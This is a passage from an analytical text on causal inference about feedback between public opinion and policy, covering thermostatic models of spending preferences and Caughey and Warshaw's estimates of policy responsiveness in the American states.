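| 10 | 5 | −89 | 50 | −200 |
| Long run | 0 | −100 | 50 | falls without limit |

The controlled effect is 50 cents at every horizon, but the total effect shrinks from 50 cents to zero as the horizon lengthens. A path-specific effect that blocks only the association's reaction to the wage is also 50 cents, because m then stays at zero.

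When p stays at 1, the wage is steady but the system has no equilibrium, because the association stops adjusting m only if y is zero, and p = 1 keeps y at 0.5. In practice, keeping the public's wish up would require a rival campaign that grew by 20 cents every period to offset the association's, and eventually one side would run out of money. If the association could lower the public's wish by no more than 50 cents, it would reach that limit in the fourth period, and the wage would stay 25 cents above its old level.

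Part of the increase would also remain if the association always set m at −0.4y instead of adding to its earlier efforts. This would be proportional control, and the wage would settle 42 cents higher. Reacting ten times as strongly would reduce the increase to 17 cents, but no finite strength of reaction would eliminate it.

Even the cumulative effect here depends on how strongly the association reacts, not on how strongly the legislature does. The deviations in the wage add up to $2.50 over all periods. If the legislature passed on all of each extra dollar (b = 1), the deviations would be 100, 60, 36 cents and so on, which also add up to $2.50. The total is the same because the association has to lower m by a dollar in either case, and it lowers m by 40 cents for each dollar of deviation. Dividing the cumulative effect by the cumulative change in the public's wish still recovers b, as in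 the dated wage model.

### What long-run data conceal

Suppose u differs between states for lasting reasons, every state has such an association, and nothing else varies. After each state has settled, actual wages and the wages people want are the same in every state. The only visible pattern is that m is low where u is high, although no arrow connects u and m directly. A researcher looking for an effect of u on the wage would find none, even though u still affects p and p still affects y.

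Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller with the same structure. The regulated variable was the sum of a disturbance and the controller's output, and the output changed in proportion to the variable's deviation from its target. The disturbance varied over about a second, roughly a hundred times as long as the controller needed to correct a sudden change. The correlations over a simulated run of 1,000 seconds were as follows.

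| Pair in the simulation | Counterpart in the wage model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and regulated variable | u and y | 0.043 |
| Controller output and regulated variable | m and y | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controller output | u and m | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these runs as indistinguishable from zero. So the two pairs with a direct causal link have no detectable correlation, while the pair without one is almost perfectly correlated. The controller's output changes at a rate proportional to the regulated variable's deviation from its target. Over a long enough period, a quantity that changes smoothly and stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change, so the output is uncorrelated with the regulated variable. A longer run of data would not reveal a correlation. The wage model moves in steps, so its m and y are nearly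 uncorrelated only if u changes slowly.

How much a researcher would find depends on how quickly u varies. Suppose a fraction f of any departure in u carries over to the next period, with new random changes each time. The slope from a regression of the wage on u in the same period is then

0.5(1 − f) / (1 − 0.8f)

If half of each departure carries over, the slope is 0.42, close to the controlled effect. If 99 percent carries over, the slope is 0.02, because the association has time to offset most of each change. The correlation between m and y also falls, from 0.19 to 0.02. Slow changes in opinion would therefore appear to have almost no influence on the wage, and quick changes a lot.

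The same thing happens when researchers follow a single lasting change. A study that could detect wage differences of at least 10 cents would find an effect of the one-dollar rise in u through period 7, when 10.5 cents remain, but none from period 8 on. Neither result would be a mistake, but it would be a mistake to report, based on the later test, that the public "has no influence."

Many methods for finding causes in data rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are uncorrelated only when the causal graph implies it. The usual defence is that effects along different paths would cancel only by an improbable coincidence. If a push raised the wage by 50 cents along one path and lowered it by 50 cents along another, changing either effect by a cent would reveal the link.

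Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, argues that this defence does not cover regulation, which removes the correlation without such a coincidence. The long-run effect would still be zero if the association reacted with 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.4, or if the legislature were more or less responsive. Some apparent coincidences may also be regulation. In an example that Weinberger takes from Daniel Steel, a city improves its roads, which encourages speeding, and hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths unchanged. The planners could do this without calculating the number of police in advance, by hiring more whenever deaths rise.

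However, the persuader model produces complete adaptation only if all of m carries over from one period to the next. If people forgot 10 percent of the association's message each period, the wage would settle 17 cents above its old level. If they forgot 1 percent, it would settle 2.4 cents above, which researchers could easily mistake for zero in noisy data. Complete adaptation is more plausible if the association raises its budget to make up for what people forget and stops only when the wage returns to its old level.

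Weinberger goes further and argues that the causal relation really is absent at the longer time scale. Turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat warms the room for a few minutes but does not cause the room's temperature an hour later. This fairly describes the total effect of u on y in the wage model, but not the effect of p on y, because holding the public's wish a dollar higher raises the wage by 50 cents at any time scale.

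Several kinds of evidence could reveal the hidden link. The television series would still work as an instrument for preferences if researchers measured its effects early, since the wage changes by half as much as the public's wish in every period. Once both have returned to their old values, the same calculation divides zero by zero. Researchers could also look for a third party whose efforts rise and fall with u, or compare states where the association had to stop campaigning. Blom and Mooij give conditions under which experiments on settled systems can show that perfect adaptation is present, and test those conditions on protein signalling in cells. For the wage, researchers could detect the link if they changed u and found that m had moved the opposite way while y had not moved.

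## Public spending and the thermostat model of opinion

In the wage examples, the public wanted a particular wage. Surveys on public spending usually ask instead whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on an area such as defence, so the answers depend on what it already spends. If the defence budget rises, people can switch from "too little" to "too much" without changing their minds about how much defence they want.

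Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, describes such answers with a short equation:

R = P\* − P

Here P is the actual level of policy, although it stood for preferences in the wage models. P\* is the level the public wants, called its absolute preference. R, its relative preference, is how much more or less policy it wants than it now has. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the two match. R is like the thermostat's signal to the heating, and policy moves in the direction of R if politicians respond to it.

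### Which preference to hold fixed

Suppose policy closes 30 percent of the gap each year, so that next year's P equals P + 0.3R. Policy starts at the level the public wants. The table compares a public that permanently wants one unit more than before with a public that always wants one unit more than it has.

| Year | Policy, P\* raised by 1 | R, P\* raised by 1 | Policy, R held at 1 | P\* needed to hold R at 1 |
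|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Long run | 1 | 0 | rises without limit | rises without limit |

If we hold the absolute preference fixed, policy eventually reaches the level the public wants, and the long-run effect is 1. Holding the relative preference fixed instead makes policy rise by 0.3 every year, so there is no finite long-run effect. As the last column shows, the level the public wants has to rise whenever policy does for the public to keep wanting one unit more.

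Whether outcomes feed back on preferences also depends on which variable is used to measure preferences. In this model P\* does not react to policy, so the controlled and total effects of changing it are both 1. But R falls by one unit for every unit that policy rises. Two analysts who agree on every fact about this public could therefore disagree about whether it adjusts its preferences to policy, because one uses P\* and the other uses R.

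R is an awkward target for an intervention because it is defined as the difference between P\* and P. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism that sets a variable, but R has no mechanism apart from those that set P\* and P. With policy held at a given level, R can rise only if P\* rises, so changing R means changing P\*.

Falsifying the polls that legislators read would be an intervention on the polls. If legislators kept acting on the year-0 poll, policy would rise by 0.3 a year, as in the column with R held at 1, and in year 4 it would exceed the level people want. This is also the path-specific effect of raising P\* when we block the influence of policy on the polls.

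R behaves like the regulated variables in the previous section. Once policy has caught up, R is zero whether the public wants a lot of spending or a little. Across places where this has happened, R would therefore show no relationship to policy, even though P\* would be perfectly correlated with it.

### How the American public reacted to budgets

Wlezien tested whether R falls when spending rises, using American data for 1977 to 1991. Wlezien measured R as net support, the percentage of survey respondents who say "too little" minus the percentage who say "too much", and policy as the yearly inflation-adjusted percentage change in appropriations, the sums that Congress authorises. Since no survey measured P\*, Wlezien used dislike of the Soviet Union to stand in for it on defence, and expectations about the economy on social programmes.

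For defence, a 1 percent rise in appropriations lowered net support by 2.7 points, with a standard error of 0.41. There were only 15 yearly observations, but excluding the two years of fastest growth under Reagan changed the estimate only slightly, to 2.5. For five social programmes taken together (75 observations), net support for a programme hardly responded to that programme's own budget but did respond to total social appropriations, by 0.18 points per 1 percent. Of the five, only welfare showed a statistically significant response to its own budget. Wlezien found no reliable response for crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

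Because the survey question refers to current spending, a negative coefficient is evidence that people notice budgets but doesn't show that they want a different level. If everyone noticed fully and P\* stayed the same, the coefficient would be exactly −1 with support and policy measured in the same units. But net support is measured in percentage points and policy in money, so the theory predicts only the sign.

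The estimates still allow a rough conversion into absolute preferences. If dislike of the Soviet Union had stayed constant and the defence budget had not grown, net support for defence spending would have risen by 11.5 points a year. Appropriations would have had to grow by 4.3 percent a year to cancel that rise (11.53/2.70), so Wlezien infers that the defence budget the public wanted grew by about that much each year. The corresponding figure for social spending is 8.1 percent.

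Simultaneity is less of a problem here than in the wage regressions. If politicians raise spending when the public wants more, that pushes the estimate upwards, so it can't have produced the negative sign. The timing of the polls matters more. An earlier study by Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett found no public reaction to defence budgets, and Wlezien attributes this partly to their averaging of polls over each year. Most of the reaction to a year's defence budget already appears in polls from the end of the previous calendar year, just after Congress has decided on it. Averaging mixes opinion from before and after the decision, which hides the public's reaction to the budget and exaggerates the government's reaction to public opinion.

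### Estimates in both directions

Soroka and Wlezien (2009), in *The Thermostatic Model*, argue that politicians would have little reason to follow opinion if the public did not notice what they did. So where the public reacts to policy, policy should also react to the public. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, estimated both reactions for the United States, Britain and Canada, using between 13 and 26 yearly observations per equation and filling in some missing polls by interpolation. One equation relates net support to spending in the same year. The other relates the change in spending to the party in power and to net support a year earlier, when governments make most budget decisions.

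The table lists the areas where both effects were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The last column gives their product, in which the units cancel. This product is the loop gain, roughly the share of a gap that the system closes in a year.

| Area | Change in net support per extra billion spent | Billions added next year per point of net support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence | −0.21 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
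| US welfare | −0.77 | 0.38 | −0.29 |
| US health | −0.14 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| US education | −0.40 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| US environment | −1.67 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| UK defence | −15.0 | 0.029 | −0.44 |
| UK health | −4.0 | 0.036 | −0.14 |
| Canadian welfare | −1.24 | 0.35 | −0.43 |

For American defence, a 10-point rise in net support adds $4.7 billion to the next budget, and the extra money lowers net support by 1 point. The invented 30 percent is therefore within the range of the estimates, but towards the fast end. These estimates are rough because, in the American and Canadian equations, opinion also depends on its own value a year earlier, so an increase in spending continues to affect opinion after the first year.

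The American defence figure is also fragile. When the equation includes public debt, the effect of opinion falls from 0.47 to 0.09 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Soroka and Wlezien left debt out because it moved closely with party control and had the wrong sign for domestic programmes, but in the defence equation it had the right sign and a strong effect. They did find a clear effect of opinion on defence when they used appropriations instead of money spent.

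The British public reacted to budgets most consistently and the Canadian public least. Soroka and Wlezien had predicted this order because several governments spend on the same things in a federal country, which makes it harder to see what any one of them is doing. The order was different for governments' responses to opinion, which had a significant effect on spending in five of six areas in the United States, two of six in Canada and two of four in Britain. Soroka and Wlezien suggest that a cabinet that dominates parliament can ignore opinion between elections more easily than a president who needs Congress, but three countries are too few to separate this effect from other differences between them.

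Wlezien and Soroka's *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link* (2012) extended the comparison to 17 countries, using four waves of surveys between 1985 and 2006. It measured opinion with a question about cuts in government spending in general, scored from −100 (everyone strongly favours cuts) to +100 (everyone strongly opposes them).

| Direction | Effect | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
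| Spending to opinion | Points of support per extra percent of GDP spent | −0.71 to −0.88 |
| Opinion to spending | Percentage points of spending growth per point of support | 0.04 to 0.07 |

When the public was 10 points more favourable to spending, spending growth was 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points higher the following year. The reaction of opinion to spending was −2.3 in a country with little fiscal federalism and −0.2 (indistinguishable from zero) in a highly federal one. This contrast is estimated from 31 observations from 13 countries.

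In the same data, a country's support for spending in 1996 had almost no correlation (0.04) with how much its spending grew over the next ten years. This fits the model poorly, because if policy closes a gap a little every year, more of the effect should be visible after a decade than after one year. Perhaps what people wanted changed a great deal after 1996, or a score of, say, −30 may not mean the same distance from the desired budget in every country. The second possibility would matter because most of the variation in these data is between countries rather than over time.

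### Policies that build their own support

A rival theory predicts the opposite feedback, in which generous policies increase support for generosity because people who receive a pension or use a public health service come to depend on it and defend it. The political scientist Paul Pierson described this as increasing returns. Breznau (2014), in *Simultaneous Feedback between Public Opinion and Social Policy*, compares this theory with the thermostat model and points out that tests of both had examined one direction of influence at a time.

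The two accounts conflict less than they seem to if they concern different preferences. Suppose each unit of policy raises the level people want by half a unit:

P\* = w + 0.5P

where w is everything else that affects what people want. Substituting this into the definition of R gives

R = w − 0.5P

The coefficient of policy is still negative, as in a thermostat, even though more spending raises the level of spending people want. R would rise with policy only if an extra unit of spending raised that level by more than one unit.

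The total effect does change. If w rises by one unit and policy again closes 30 percent of the current gap each year, policy is 0.30 units higher after one year, 0.56 after two, 0.77 after three, and eventually 2. The controlled effect, with P\* held one unit higher, is still 1 in the long run.

Inattention would produce the same data. Suppose policy has no effect on P\*, but people notice only half of any change in policy. Their answers then follow P\* − 0.5P, and a one-unit rise in P\* again moves policy by 2 in the long run. People end up with 2 more units in both cases, but they want all 2 in the first case and only 1 in the second. Surveys of relative preferences therefore cannot show whether people have come to want more of a programme or have failed to notice how large it is.

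As a stand-in for P\*, Wlezien and Soroka use a separate measure of absolute preferences, an index of how far people think the government should be responsible for things such as health care, jobs and housing. Controlling for this index blocks any effect that spending has by changing what people want, so if spending builds support, the coefficient of spending should become more negative. Instead, it went from −0.88 to −0.75. But they also added unemployment to the same model, and both estimates have standard errors of about 0.4, so this is little evidence against positive feedback.

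### Breznau's simultaneous model

*Positive Returns and Equilibrium* (Breznau 2017) estimates a model in which opinion and social policy affect each other without delay. It uses international surveys, social spending figures, and an index of how far benefits let people live without selling their labour. Breznau concludes in favour of "positive returns", a version of Pierson's theory that also covers cuts. In this version, generous policy and support for it sustain each other, and so do cuts and weaker support.

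This conclusion assumes that each country has reached an equilibrium between opinion and policy, because the data compare countries at one time. It also assumes that other countries can be used as evidence of what a country's opinion and policy would have been under different conditions. Because there are few countries, Breznau has to constrain the model to get meaningful results. Breznau (2018), in *Simultaneous Feedback Models with Macro-Comparative Cross-Sectional Data*, adds that the method suits causes that act on each other simultaneously, or quickly enough to look simultaneous.

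A small example shows how much the constraints can matter. Suppose support for social policy and its generosity have a correlation of 0.5 across countries. Both are in standard deviations, and the outside influences on them are unrelated. If b is the effect of opinion on policy and c the effect of policy on opinion, the data require only that

b + c = 0.5(1 + bc)

This is one equation with two unknowns, and all of the following pairs satisfy it:

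| Opinion to policy, b | Policy to opinion, c | Account it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.33 | Policy builds support |
| 0.50 | 0 | No feedback |
| 0.80 | −0.50 | Policy reduces support |

An analyst who assumed that the two effects were equal would estimate each at 0.27, and that assumption alone would rule out negative feedback. Data on more countries would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but would not show which row is correct. Determining that requires a defensible restriction or outside causes that affect only opinion or only policy.

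Equilibrium data also favour one of the theories because they can't show the thermostat at work. In the thermostat model, R is zero in every country once policy has caught up with preferences. A comparison of settled countries can still show whether publics prefer a higher level of provision where policies are more generous. A positive result would concern that preferred level, P\*, and would be compatible with the negative estimates for R.

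Breznau presents the 2017 model as exploratory. An earlier dissertation, *Public Opinion and Social Policy* (2013), concluded that opinion probably affects social policy in some democracies but not in general, and that stable institutions keep the two aligned. On that view, much of the correlation across countries would come from a common cause, which would violate the example's assumption that outside influences are unrelated.

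### When opinion reacts

To behave like a thermostat, people need to know only whether spending has gone up or down, and perhaps whether by a lot or a little. Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2019), in *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness*, checked whether newspapers supply this information by counting sentences about rising and falling defence spending in two American newspapers from 1980 to 2015. The balance of these sentences had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual change in appropriations, and it pointed in the wrong direction in only 7 of 36 years. Newspapers may report far less often on spending changes in less prominent programmes.

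This may be why people often react to budgets as a whole. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) studied American opinion on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019. An extra $100 billion of total social spending lowered net support in the average area by 2.4 points, while spending in the area itself had no significant effect. The reaction was clearest for health and the environment, and opinion on education hardly reacted to any variable in the model.

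They also found that P\*, the public's preferred level of spending, rose a long way as national income grew, so net support did not collapse even though budgets had grown enormously. But national income and social spending were correlated at 0.95 over the period, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues note that the effect of each appears only when the model includes both. The estimates therefore rely on the years in which spending grew unusually fast or slowly compared with the economy.

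People may also react to the president's party. Net support for social spending was about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents, after controlling for government spending. Adding the president's party to the model reduced the estimated effect of spending only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.1 points per $100 billion. Wlezien found no separate party effect in the data up to 1991, so this reaction may have developed since. Some of it could be a reaction to policy that budget figures don't capture, such as new laws.

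Recent polls fit this pattern. Good Authority's *On trade, public opinion is already moving away from Trump* (2025) reports that Americans increasingly rejected the president's view of trade as a threat to the economy, citing a Gallup poll from early February, a few weeks after the inauguration. By October, Tesler's *Americans are in an unusually liberal fiscal policy mood* (2025) found historically strong support for liberal fiscal policies under a Republican president. The thermostat model also seems to apply outside budgets. *Immigration as a thermostat?*, which covers Western Europe from 1980 to 2017, argues that public demand responds to changes in immigration policy.

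When the public reacts to the president's party, responsiveness is harder to measure because measured R can change before policy does. Suppose the public comes to want more social spending and elects a Democrat for that reason. Net support would fall as soon as the new president took office, so a Congress that followed the polls would see less support for more spending before it had increased spending at all. Blocking only the path from spending to opinion would leave this reaction in place. To remove it, an analyst would also have to treat the election as an outcome that feeds back on preferences.

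## Eight decades of policy in the American states

The American states offer a better chance to separate reactions to parties from reactions to policies, because they change governors and laws at different times under the same president. In the early 1930s, Idaho and Vermont had almost identical policies. Both taxed incomes, neither had a sales tax or a minimum wage, and neither allowed women on juries. By the early 2000s, Vermont was pioneering liberal policies such as same-sex marriage, and Idaho conservative ones such as work requirements for welfare. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw 2018) used data for 1936 to 2014 to estimate how far changes like these follow public opinion. *Dynamic Democracy* (Caughey and Warshaw 2022) extended the data to 2020 and estimated the effects again.

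### Scores for policy and opinion

The book's data cover 186 policies, of which 115 are economic (such as taxes and welfare benefits), 62 are cultural (such as abortion and gun control) and 9 are racial. A policy qualifies only if the state government more or less directly controls it, which excludes outcomes such as graduation rates. Issues arise and disappear over time, and only 11 of the policies have data for every year. The survey data have even more gaps. For the 296 economic questions, 97 percent of the combinations of question and year are empty.

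Caughey and Warshaw therefore treat each policy and each survey question as an imperfect sign of a position between liberal and conservative. They assume that the share of a group that gives the conservative answer to a question is

share = Φ[(kθ − d) / √(1 + k²σ²)]

Here θ is the group's average conservatism and σ is how much its members differ in conservatism. The number d is higher for questions on which only very conservative people give the conservative answer, and k is higher for questions that divide liberals from conservatives more sharply. The function Φ uses the normal curve to turn any number into a share between 0 and 1. For example, if k and σ are 1 and d is 0, then 64 percent of a group with θ = 0.5 give the conservative answer. Once k and d are known, researchers can place groups on one scale even if the groups answered different questions in different years.

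The groups are defined by state, race, urban or rural residence and sometimes education. The model estimates each group's θ from its answers, similar groups and its own past. The state's mass conservatism is the average of these estimates, weighted by each group's share of the state's population. A similar formula gives the state's policy conservatism, but it omits σ because a state government is a single actor.

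Mass conservatism is meant to be an absolute preference, so Caughey and Warshaw say they used only questions that do not refer to current policy. But some of the economic items have labels such as "Gov. should do more" and "Reduce farm spending", which sound like questions about relative preferences.

### The panel equation

The main equation is

y(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + ρ₁y(s,t−1) + ρ₂y(s,t−2) + βx(s,t−1) + ε(s,t)

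where y(s,t) is the policy conservatism of state s in year t and x is its mass conservatism. It resembles the legislature's equation in the dated wage model, with a second lag and two sets of constants.

The constant α(s) accounts for whatever stays the same in a state for the whole period, such as a political culture that makes both its public and its laws conservative, and γ(t) accounts for whatever affects all states equally in one year, such as a Supreme Court ruling. The terms with ρ₁ and ρ₂ account for policy in the previous two years, and ε is everything else. The coefficient β is policy's additional move to the right after a year in which the public was one unit more conservative than usual for that state.

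A unit is one standard deviation across all states and years. Economic opinion predicts economic policy, and cultural opinion predicts cultural policy. The estimates below are for 1937 to 2020, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Economic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion last year, β | 0.08 (0.02) | 0.08 (0.03) |
| Policy last year, ρ₁ | 0.42 (0.03) | 0.36 (0.02) |
| Policy two years ago, ρ₂ | 0.34 (0.03) | 0.29 (0.02) |
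| Slope from comparing states | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The one-year effects are less than a sixth of the slopes in the last row, which come from comparing conservative states with liberal ones. The one-year effects are also small in practical terms. Caughey and Warshaw calculate that a shift of 0.05 in economic policy in 2020 corresponded to a 1.3-percentage-point higher chance of a right-to-work law, which bans contracts that require workers to join or pay a union, and to a maximum welfare benefit $1.94 lower. A shift of 0.08 would correspond proportionally to about 2 percentage points and $3. The maximum benefit was $575 in New York and $168 in Mississippi.

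### From one year to the long run

If opinion stays one standard deviation higher, like the fixed wish in the dated wage model, policy eventually rises by β/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂). With the coefficients in the table, this gives

economic: 0.08 / (1 − 0.42 − 0.34) = 0.33

cultural: 0.08 / (1 − 0.36 − 0.29) = 0.23

Caughey and Warshaw themselves report 0.31 and 0.24. Rounding in the published coefficients is enough to explain the differences. The same coefficients also give the path to the long run:

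| Years after the change | Economic policy | Cultural policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Long run | 0.33 | 0.23 |

These are controlled effects because the calculation holds opinion at its new level however policy changes. The one-year effect doesn't require this assumption, since this year's policy cannot affect last year's opinion.

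The long-run figures depend heavily on how much policy carries over from one period to the next. According to Caughey and Warshaw, similar models that treat the policy scores as exact typically have lag coefficients between 0.7 and 0.9. If β stayed at 0.08, a lag coefficient of 0.7 would imply a long-run effect of 0.27, and a coefficient of 0.9 would imply 0.80, though β would probably change too.

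Splitting the data shows the same sensitivity. The long-run figures in the next table again follow from the published coefficients.

| | Economic, one year | Economic, long run | Cultural, one year | Cultural, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936–1964 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1965–1992 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 1993–2020 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Outside the South | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
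| South | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The effect of opinion on economic policy within a year is larger for the period since 1993 than for the whole period (0.12 against 0.08), but the long-run effect is smaller (0.23 against 0.33). The model for separate eras gives each state a new constant in each era. These constants absorb slow changes that the main model counts as persistence, so less of opinion's effect appears to carry over from year to year.

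The increase in the one-year economic effect since the earlier eras is statistically significant, but the cultural differences between eras and the differences between regions are not. These results partly revise the 2018 article, in which Caughey and Warshaw found that responsiveness was especially evident on social issues and had increased over time. They also warn in the book that some of the increase may come from measurement, because a single left–right scale now explains more of the variation in opinions and laws than it once did.

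### What the total effect would add

To turn the controlled effect into a total effect, we need to know how policy changes opinion. Let b be the long-run controlled effect and c the long-run change in mass conservatism per unit of policy conservatism. If a lasting influence would raise mass conservatism by one unit when policy does not change, its total effect on policy is b/(1 − bc), as in the static wage model.

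| Reaction of opinion to policy, c | Economic total effect | Cultural total effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| +0.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The total and controlled effects are fairly close because b is small. Even if each unit of conservative policy eventually made the public half a unit more conservative, the total effect on economic policy would exceed the controlled effect by only a fifth.

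The comparison between states gives some evidence about c. The long-run controlled effect is about two thirds of the slope between states for economic issues and one third for cultural ones, so something else must contribute to the slopes if the estimates are right. If that is entirely feedback from policy to opinion, and the outside influences on the two are unrelated, the equation used earlier for Breznau's data, b + c = r(1 + bc), applies approximately, with the slope as r. It gives c = 0.23 for economic issues and 0.53 for cultural ones, and total effects of 0.36 and 0.26.

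A common cause could explain the gap equally well. A state's religious history, for example, may have made both its abortion laws and its public conservative long before 1936. The constant α(s) removes the effect of such a cause from the panel estimates but not from the comparison between states.

### Close elections as a test of feedback

A more direct test requires changes in policy that opinion did not produce. Caughey and Warshaw use a regression discontinuity design, which compares states where a Republican barely won an election with states where one barely lost. Chance largely decides the winner when the vote is near 50 percent, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. For state legislatures, they compare states where Republicans barely won a majority in the lower house with states where they barely missed one.

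They then measured how mass conservatism changed over the next two years, averaging the economic and cultural scores.

| Republican control of | Change in mass conservatism | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Governorship, 1936–2017 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| State house, 1968–2016 | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

A change of party therefore does not quickly move the public far in either direction. A jump of a tenth of a standard deviation, for example, lies outside both intervals.

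The results are much less informative about reactions to policy, because a change of party changes policy only slightly. In elections since 1993, a narrow Republican win made policy more conservative by the following year, by 0.09 for governors and 0.08 for state houses. In earlier decades, the estimates were close to zero. If party control affects opinion only through policy, and always moved policy as much as it has since 1993, dividing the intervals for its effect on opinion by these policy effects gives a reaction per unit of policy between −0.2 and 0.8 for governors, and between −0.4 and 0.4 for state houses. The true uncertainty is wider, because the policy effects are uncertain and were smaller for much of the period.

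These ranges cover only the first two years, and a slow reaction could later grow well beyond them. Suppose 80 percent of any change in opinion carries over to the next year, and c is 0.53, which is enough to explain the whole cultural gap. A policy shift of 0.09 would then move opinion by less than 0.02 in two years, which is inside both intervals.

Some plausible kinds of feedback take decades. The share of Vermonters born in other states rose from 27 percent in 1960 to 54 percent in 2000. If some of them chose Vermont for its liberal policies, those policies made its public more liberal without changing anyone's mind. Children who grow up with a policy may also come to regard it as normal. Neither effect would show up two years after a close election.

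These estimates also don't capture reactions that pass through national politics. Caughey and Warshaw observe that economic conservatism in the country as a whole rises under Democratic control and liberal policymaking and falls under Republican control, as the thermostatic model predicts. That is odd for a measure of absolute preferences, and it may mean that the preferred level itself reacts or that some questions measure relative preferences after all. Such a reaction affects all states together, so the constants γ(t) remove it from the panel estimates, and it cancels when we compare narrow winners with narrow losers.

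Voters do react to the party in power in another way, by electing fewer of its candidates to the legislature. Narrowly winning the governorship reduces a party's share of state senate seats by about 5 percentage points at the next election. Its share of lower house seats falls by about 3 points, but the interval includes zero. Narrowly winning a majority in the lower house reduces a party's share of seats there by about 3 points at the next election. Caughey and Warshaw think some voters are balancing, which means supporting the opposition to keep policy moderate. But the penalty is the same after they adjust for how much policy changed, so voters may be punishing the party in power regardless of what it did.

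An analyst who measured preferences by votes would therefore find negative feedback that does not appear in mass conservatism. The choice of measure also affects the controlled effect, because holding mass conservatism fixed does not stop this electoral loop, just as fixing the wage people want did not stop the wage–price loop. The long-run effects of 0.33 and 0.23 include whatever voters do to restrain the governing party.

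### Party control as a path from opinion to policy

Opinion may also affect policy through elections. A more conservative public may elect more Republicans, who then pass more conservative laws. Or politicians already in office, of either party, may follow opinion. To compare the two, Caughey and Warshaw added party control to the panel equation as an index from 0 to 3, counting how many of the governorship, state house and state senate Republicans held. The effect of opinion barely changed, and they conclude that at most a quarter of it comes through party control. The effect was also about the same in years that did not follow an election, when party control almost never changes.

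Opinion affects policy only slightly through party control because it has little short-term effect on who wins elections. In the estimates for 1993 to 2020, flipping one of the three institutions to the Republicans would take a rise of about eight standard deviations in economic conservatism or four in cultural conservatism. Each institution under Republican control makes economic policy 0.049 more conservative and cultural policy 0.045 more conservative. The effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in conservatism through party control is therefore about 0.049/8 = 0.006 for economic policy and 0.045/4 = 0.011 for cultural policy, or about 5 and 19 percent of the one-year effects for that period.

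A lasting change in opinion has more time to act through this path. Since 1993, 58 percent of a change in party control has persisted after two years, so a permanent rise in conservatism eventually affects control about 2.4 times as much as it does at first (1/0.42). This raises the shares to roughly 11 percent for economic policy and 35 percent for cultural policy. These figures combine estimates from different models and are only a guide, but they suggest that the limit of a quarter may not hold in the long run. Over decades, party loyalties also shift towards the party that matches a state's conservatism, which would strengthen this path further.

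The direct effect of opinion can include policy changes that elections bring about without changing party control, as an example from Virginia shows. After the 2017 election, officials settled a tied race by drawing a name from a bowl, and Republicans kept the lower house by 51 seats to 49. The party had long resisted expanding Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, but twenty Republican members then helped to pass an expansion. The *New York Times* attributed the change to the party's near defeat. The method would count this as a direct effect because control of the house had not changed.

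Adding party control to the equation would isolate the direct effect only if nothing else affected both party control and policy. Candidates' ideology affects both. Caughey and Warshaw find that when either party's candidate for governor is one standard deviation more conservative, the Republican vote share is about 8 points lower. A Republican who wins in a liberal state is therefore likely to be a moderate, and will probably govern like one.

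Suppose, in invented units, that

control = 0.2 × opinion + moderation + chance

policy = 0.06 × opinion + 0.05 × control − 0.05 × moderation

where opinion, moderation and chance are unrelated and have equal variance, and moderation means that of the Republican candidates. A one-unit change in opinion changes policy by 0.07, of which 0.01 passes through control. But among states with the same party in control, those with more conservative publics tend to have less moderate Republicans. A regression that includes control but omits moderation credits part of this difference to opinion. It gives a direct effect of 0.065 instead of 0.06, so party control seems to carry half as much as it really does.

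The error can also go the other way. If the omitted factor is a business lobby that helps Republicans win and also moves policy to the right by 0.05 per unit, the regression gives a direct effect of 0.055. Party control then appears to account for 0.015, which is 50% more than the true figure.

Measuring candidates' moderation would solve the problem in this example, but not if candidates adapt to opinion, as the data suggest they do. The median Democratic legislator in Oklahoma is about as conservative as the median Republican legislator in New York. If candidates adapt, moderation would be a recanting witness, because opinion affects it and it affects policy both through who wins and through what the winners do. Caughey and Warshaw acknowledge that their split requires strong assumptions and that its exact size is uncertain.

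### Confounding and measurement

The constants in the panel equation remove stable differences between states and changes common to all of them, but not changes within one state that affect both opinion and policy. If a state's mining industry declines, for example, its voters and legislators may both move to the right, even if neither group pays attention to the other. Caughey and Warshaw say they cannot conclusively rule out such confounding. They recommend looking for changes in public preferences that are as good as random, as the television series was in the wage example. They also had no yearly measure of interest groups, which may affect both opinion and policy.

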